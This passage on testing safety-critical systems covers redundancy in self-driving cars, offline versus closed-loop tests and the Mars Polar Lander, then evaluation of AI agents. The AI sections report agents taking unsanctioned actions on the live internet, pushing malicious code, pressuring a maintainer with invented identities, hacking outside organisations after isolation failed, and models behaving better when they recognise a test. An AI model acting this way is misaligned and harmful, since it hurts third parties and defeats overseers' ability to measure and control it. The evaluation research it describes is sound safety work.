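Mobileye has kept separate camera and radar-lidar systems, each of which can detect everything the car needs to detect (lidar measures distance with laser light). It later described an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, which it uses in place of a simple vote. A primary system proposes what to do, a guardian system checks the proposal, and a fallback system takes over if the guardian rejects it. The car does the wrong thing only if two of the three are wrong, so its safety still depends on how often two of them are wrong at the same time.

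The argument is mathematically valid, but its weak point is the evidence for c. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. To show directly that c is 1 for a pair in this example, the developer would have to rule out a joint failure rate above about 1 in 3 billion. That would take 9 billion trials, which is the amount of testing the method was supposed to avoid.

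The developer can get a looser limit by studying the failures of one system. Suppose the camera system has failed 1,000 times in representative driving, and the radar-lidar system was right every time. By the 3/n rule, the radar-lidar system could fail in up to 0.3% of the camera's failures. Dividing this by the radar-lidar system's overall failure rate of 0.000018 gives a c of up to about 160. This is useful evidence, but collecting 1,000 camera failures at that rate takes about 55 million trials.

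A method that takes less testing is to look for conditions that could make both systems fail and test each system in those conditions. If the camera fails in 1 of 100 snowy merges and the radar-lidar system in 1 of 50, and their failures within snowy merges are independent, they fail together in 1 of 5,000 snowy merges. The developer can do the same for other conditions, such as rain, dirt on the sensors and hidden vehicles, then weight each result by how often the condition occurs. The estimate may be too low because some merges within each condition are harder than others. The developer should therefore also record both systems in the worst conditions and count how often they fail together.

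Some shared causes don't depend on the road. Both systems may rely on the same map, clock, power supply or calibration, or on training data that the same people labelled by the same rules. If those rules leave out people lying in the road, for example, both systems may learn to ignore them. An assessor who wants to accept a c of 10 or 100 should ask for a list of everything the systems share, and for tests in which each shared item goes wrong.

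### Component scores that do not predict driving

A component can also pass its tests because they measure the wrong thing. Suppose one perception system misses a car in 10 of 10,000 merges, for an accuracy of 99.9%, and another slightly misjudges the distance in 100 of 10,000, for an accuracy of 99%. If one in five missed cars leads to a collision, and one in 200 misjudged distances does, the more accurate system causes an average of two collisions per 10,000 merges and the less accurate one causes 0.5.

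Tests with simulated perception errors can mislead developers too. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some error models only delete or misplace real objects, so they never produce a phantom car. A planner could pass every test with such a model and still brake hard for things that are not there.

Results often differ most between offline and closed-loop tests. In an offline test, engineers run a network on recorded images and compare its outputs with the correct ones. In a closed-loop test, the outputs control the car, so each error affects the images the network receives next.

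Suppose two networks each choose a heading that is wrong by half a degree in every image. One always errs to the left, and the other errs to the left or right at random. Their average errors in an offline test are identical. At 20 metres per second, an uncorrected error of half a degree moves the car sideways by 0.17 metres per second. After ten seconds, the first network has put the car 1.7 metres off course, enough to leave its lane. With ten decisions a second, the second network's errors mostly cancel, and the car is typically less than 0.2 metres off.

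A good network would steer back when the car drifted. But the recordings come from a human driver who stayed near the middle of the lane, so they contain few images of a car that has drifted. An offline test may contain almost no evidence about whether the network can recover. The TaxiNet network had a similar problem, since it was much less accurate when the plane was far from the centre line.

Experiments with networks that steer directly from camera images have found this gap. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues found that two networks with the same offline error could drive very differently in simulation. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Haq, Shin and colleagues found that offline tests missed many of the safety violations that closed-loop tests caught, although large offline errors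 always led to a violation in the closed loop.

So a bad offline result is good evidence against a network, but a good result is only weak evidence for it. Developers can sensibly use offline tests to reject networks early. Haq and colleagues looked for situations in which offline tests would be as accurate as closed-loop ones but found none, so developers cannot skip the closed-loop tests in cases that look easy. Both studies used research networks with a narrow task, and the gap between offline and closed-loop results may be smaller for a modern car with separate tracking and planning software. A developer who wants to rely on offline scores would have to show that those scores predict closed-loop failures for that car.

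### Harm with every part working as specified

The most difficult case for component testing is a system that causes harm even though every part meets its specification. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that this happens because safety is a property of the whole system. A perfectly reliable component can still contribute to an accident through its interaction with the others. One of her examples is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

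The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could identify only the most probable cause. The review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, described it in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000):

1. The lander unfolded its three legs about 1,500 metres above the surface. A sensor in each leg was there to detect touchdown, but the movement of unfolding could make it send a brief false signal.
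2. The software stored the false signal as a touchdown.
3. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It found the stored one and shut down the engines.
4. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

Engineers knew that the sensors could send false signals, and a system requirement prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface. But the software requirements did not mention the false signals, and the programmers did not allow for them. Testing the legs together with the software might have revealed the problem. The team ran such a test, but the sensors had faulty wiring. After correcting the wiring, the team did not repeat the part of the test in which the legs unfolded.

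Engineers who design with assume-guarantee contracts can reply that the lander had a missing requirement. In their terms, the two sides of the connection did not match:

- The legs guaranteed that if the lander had touched down, the sensors would send a signal.
- The software assumed that if the sensors had sent a signal, the lander had touched down.

The first statement does not imply the second. The legs could pass every test of their guarantee, and the software could pass every test in which its assumption was true. If somebody had written both statements down and compared them, the mismatch would have been obvious. The reply is strong for this accident because the necessary knowledge existed before the launch.

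But accepting this reply means accepting most of Leveson's point. No number of tests against the existing requirements will show that a requirement is missing. Evidence that the contracts are complete has to come from analysing or testing the whole system. The three-term bound from the previous section has the same gap, because its largest term is the probability that a stated assumption is false and does not cover assumptions that nobody has stated.

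After an accident, engineers can also nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented it. The reply is useful in practice only if they can find that requirement beforehand. On the lander, they could have started from the hazard of the engines stopping too early and asked what could cause the software to command this. Waymo's engineers might have found their school-bus defect in a similar way, since the cars' sensors were working and the mistake was in the decision to move.

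Redundancy gives little protection against this kind of mistake, because separate teams that work from the same incomplete requirements may all leave out the same thing. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written versions of the software for its 777 partly because keeping them separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software on the A320, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on that diversity.

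## Testing AI agents that act through software

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a file system, a command line or a web browser. The model reads a task, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, repeating this cycle until it finishes or reaches a limit. An agent can cause harm even when every part works as specified, because its tools execute harmful commands as well as useful ones.

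A trial is one run of one task in one environment. Suppose testers ask an agent to repair a program in a company's project folder and run this task 100 times. They have 100 trials but only one task. If they write nine more repair tasks and run each of the ten 10 times, they have 100 trials and ten tasks, but all ten may test for the same cause of harm. Repeating a task shows how consistently the agent behaves in that situation, which is useful because language models usually choose their outputs partly at random. It shows very little about how the agent behaves in other situations.

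### Five causes of harm

For an agent with access to files and the internet, a first table of causes could look like this:

| Cause | What goes wrong | A circumstance that brings it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous authority | The agent does something that nobody clearly allowed or forbade | A colleague's password is in the folder and would make the repair easier |
| Misconfigured boundary | The agent's actions reach systems that people thought were out of reach | The test server has a connection to the real customer database |
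| Misleading content in its inputs | The agent acts on false or hostile text | A web page contains commands for AI agents |
| Pursuit of the score | The agent meets the measure of success without doing the work | The agent can edit the tests that the program has to pass |
| Interaction with other agents | One agent's output changes what another does | An earlier agent left notes in a shared folder |

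An agent can complete its task and still do harm, so testers have to examine its actions as well as the result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study by Levy and others of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written safety policy. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

### An incident in 122 runs

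In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

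The models misbehaved in ten of the 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If each had about nine runs, a model with a 28% chance of misbehaving per run would still have a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior.

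The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions on a public site for other agents, and later agents found and reused them. Restoring a virtual machine between runs does not undo changes an agent has made on the internet.

Four of the five causes in the table were present. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The agent was persistently pursuing a difficult goal, and it could use what other agents had left behind. The fifth was absent because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose.

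Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the mistake in the prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour. To separate the causes, testers would have to repeat the challenge in a closed copy of the environment and change one circumstance at a time. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

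### Isolation that the testers assumed

In other tests, the testers believed that the agents could not reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during testing. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access. According to an Anthropic statement quoted by the trade publication Capacity, this was false because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests. Nine days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), hacked another company.

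Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six runs were affected, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm. That is about 1 in 23,500, but it combines two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(isolation fails) × P(harm | isolation fails)

The second probability would be 1 in 1,000 if isolation had failed in 6,000 of the runs, and 1 in 10 if it had failed in only 60. As with an assume-guarantee contract, the developer has to find out how often the assumption is false. A score for solving the challenge does not measure this, however many runs it covers. Checking each environment's connections before a run starts would test this much more directly.

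### Counting tasks as well as runs

When several runs share a task, their results tend to be correlated, which lowers the effective sample size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed testers of language models how to allow for this with a formula from the social sciences. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. For n runs with scores s and an average score of s̄, the clustered version is

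clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs i and j of the same task. If runs of a task tend to end the same way, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks ten times. It takes an unauthorised action in every run of one task and in no run of the others, so its failure rate is 10%. The standard error is 3.0 percentage points if all the runs are treated as independent but 9.5 if they are clustered by task, so the 100 runs are about as informative as ten independent ones.

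Real tests can show nearly the same effect. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library, now automates such calculations, but according to its documentation, most published evaluations still have no error bar.

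Running the same tasks more times soon adds little precision to the average score. In an example from Miller, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Running each task ten times instead of once reduces the variance of the average by 60%, and further repeats can never bring the reduction above two thirds. Using ten times as many independent tasks would reduce the variance by 90%.

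The formula has two weaknesses for safety tests. If no run fails, it gives an error of zero, so the tester has to use the 3/n rule and count tasks instead of runs. It also needs many groups, and five causes of harm are too few to use as groups.

Runs can also share a grader or a testing session. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes two versions of a model whose rates of misaligned behaviour seemed to differ by 0.083, but the difference fell to 0.002 when the researchers measured both in the same session. An earlier grading model had also counted about twice as many cases of one behaviour as it should have.

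### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test may include a thousand requests, while a popular model receives billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from test results to behaviour in deployment. They start with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that produces only safe answers in ten attempts may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

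The method turns each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let ψ(n) be the score that 1 in n requests exceeds. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

The tester fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample, uses it to find ψ(n) for a much larger n, and converts ψ(n) back into a probability.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001 and 1 in 1,000 has one above 0.01. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On the straight line, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in n, to 3.1 at 10,000 requests and 2.0 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then produce the behaviour about 13% of the time.

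Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The probabilities in this test were very small, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

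In another test, closer to how agents behave, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the sample had made the model favour the harmful answer, the forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were wrong by 0.14 on average. That is accurate enough to be a useful warning, but the model was only choosing answers, not acting with tools over many steps as an agent would.

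The main limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the sample and the larger set from the same source, so they did not study what happens when real requests differ from the test requests. If the sample contains no web pages with hostile commands, for example, the fitted line does not account for them. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase, much less than the step to billions of requests.

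*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) presents a method for estimating how likely a rare action is for one fixed input, which the tester still has to choose. The method trains the model to take the action more often, then uses importance sampling to correct the estimate for this change. It needs no examples of the action to begin with, which helps when ordinary runs have produced none.

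### Programs that generate the tests

Language models now write many of the tests for other models. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, a tester writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and supplies the results of any tools. The model under test, called the target, responds over several turns, and a third model judges the transcript. Anthropic reports that AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over development when version 3.0 came out in May 2026 (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

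A related program, Bloom, also writes the situations. The tester describes a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and the program works through four stages:

1. A model analyses the description and any example transcripts.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. An auditor runs each scenario with the target.
4. A judge scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10.

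Bloom's "diversity" setting is the share of tests that are base scenarios, not a count of causes. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a diversity of 0.2 in a set of 50 tests means ten base scenarios, each with four altered versions. In the current version of Bloom, testers choose the kind of alteration. One kind is "noise", which Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* defines as a small change such as a different user name or tool name. Five base scenarios with two alterations each make 15 tests, but the clustered standard error should treat them as five groups.

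Changing the user name in a scenario adds no causal diversity, just as changing the colour of a van adds none. Adding emotional pressure, another standard alteration, might add some, because it could trigger a different weakness. The base scenarios may also involve different causes, but the process does not check this. A behaviour such as resisting shutdown is a type of harm, which could result from either ambiguous authority or a misleading message. Testers can write their own alterations, so they could add one for each cause in the table.

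There is good evidence that Bloom detects planted behaviour. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual traits, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from ordinary behaviour. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as much as the altered one. A harder test would plant traits that appear only in rare circumstances and measure how many of those circumstances the generated scenarios include.

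Simulated tools also limit which causes these programs can test. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor makes up the tool results and no real code runs, so a real misconfigured boundary cannot appear. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that real coding agents use, but the auditor still makes up most of the results, as *Petri Dish* shows.

The simulated environment can also change a test's outcome. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditor that tests command-line agents and can create realistic company databases and file servers. With these additions, a score for how far the agent's actions went beyond its instructions rose from 29.6 to 55.2.

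After OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the behaviours involved and concluded that current alignment tests do not cover most of them. Its researchers then used Petri to build an automated search that found the same behaviours. The search needed only a general description of each behaviour, but the researchers could write those descriptions because the incident had already happened.

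### When the model recognises the test

Many capable models can recognise tests and may behave better in them. Suppose a model takes an unsafe action in 1 of 100 runs that seem real, and never in runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, testers will see a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean runs would seem to show that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, but only about 300 of those runs tested how the model behaves in use, so the correct upper limit is 1%. If the model recognised every test, clean runs would provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

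Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how researchers tried to make tests more realistic by rewriting the seeds and adding a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%, counting only cases in which the model stated in its reasoning that it was in a test. The researchers had no firm evidence about models that recognise a test without saying so, and testers cannot remove those runs by reading the transcripts.

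More realism can weaken a test in another way. In the revised scenarios, opportunities for bad behaviour came later and among more routine material, and some models missed them. A model that passes for this reason has been falsely accepted, like the car that ignored all traffic.

The error can also go in the other direction. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a system that it would leave alone if it knew the system was real. Anthropic's prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation. AISI has not yet determined when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. A test in which the model is wrong about whether it is in a simulation may therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk in ordinary use.

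### Tools that road vehicles have and agents lack

The first missing tool is an agreed operational design domain (ODD). Sifakis proposes describing any agent by its mission, its means (including its authority over others), the rules of its surroundings and the internal conditions it needs to operate. This would sensibly outline an agent's ODD, but testers have no standard way to divide something like authority into cases and count those covered.

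The second is exposure data, such as the number of miles Waymo's cars have driven. For AI, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Without the number of runs, nobody can tell whether the risk per run rose or fell.

The third is a stable operational profile. Petri 2.0 had 181 seeds, and Anthropic calls the share that could bring out any given behaviour "largely arbitrary". Two auditors and three judges turned these seeds into 1,086 scores for each model, but this does not make the mix of scenarios more like real use. The scores can help compare models, but they are not failure rates. The real mix also changes, because people give more capable agents new kinds of work and attackers change their methods in response to defences.

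A company that uses an agent for one narrow job could still build all three tools itself. If the agent only processes invoices, the company can list the files and actions it may use, log every run, and count how often an invoice contains hostile text or an unclear instruction. It could then weight its test results by those frequencies, as a car developer does with merges, and would have to update them whenever the model or job changed.
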